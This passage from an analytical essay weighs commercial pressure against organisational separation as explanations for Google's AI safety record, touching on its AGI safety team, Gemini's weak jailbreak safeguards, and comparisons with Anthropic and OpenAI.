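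Commercial pressure explains the late report better than separation does. Google was trying to catch up in early 2025 and had a model that might put it ahead. Pressure would also explain why four companies weakened their promises to pause, since each could point to the others. It cannot easily explain Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic needs revenue from its models even more than Google does. Anthropic's founders may have given safety a higher priority, and they had the authority to act on it.

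The jailbreak result does not fit well with separation being the main cause of Google's poor results. If it were, the worst results should be in the work of the AGI safety team, which kept its distance from the product. Making current models harder to abuse is chiefly the job of Gemini Safety, whose researchers were close to the model, and the safeguards were still easy to break. The company's decision to leave the problem until its models became more dangerous probably mattered more than how close researchers were to the model.

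Separation probably delayed some useful changes. In 2023 and 2024 the AGI safety team mainly supplied tests and a policy, which it could do from a distance. The probes, the monitors on internal agents and the studies of Gemini's fine-tuning came after the team began to work with the people who build and run the model. But Gemini also became much more capable in the same period, which gave Google a reason to want safeguards it had not needed before. Even a team inside Gemini might have had to wait until Google wanted them.

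A separate team can lose resources as well as time. OpenAI reportedly withheld computing power it had promised to its Superalignment team. Google's AGI safety team kept its staff and its access to the company's models, and it could still choose to work on Gemini when its leaders decided the time was right.
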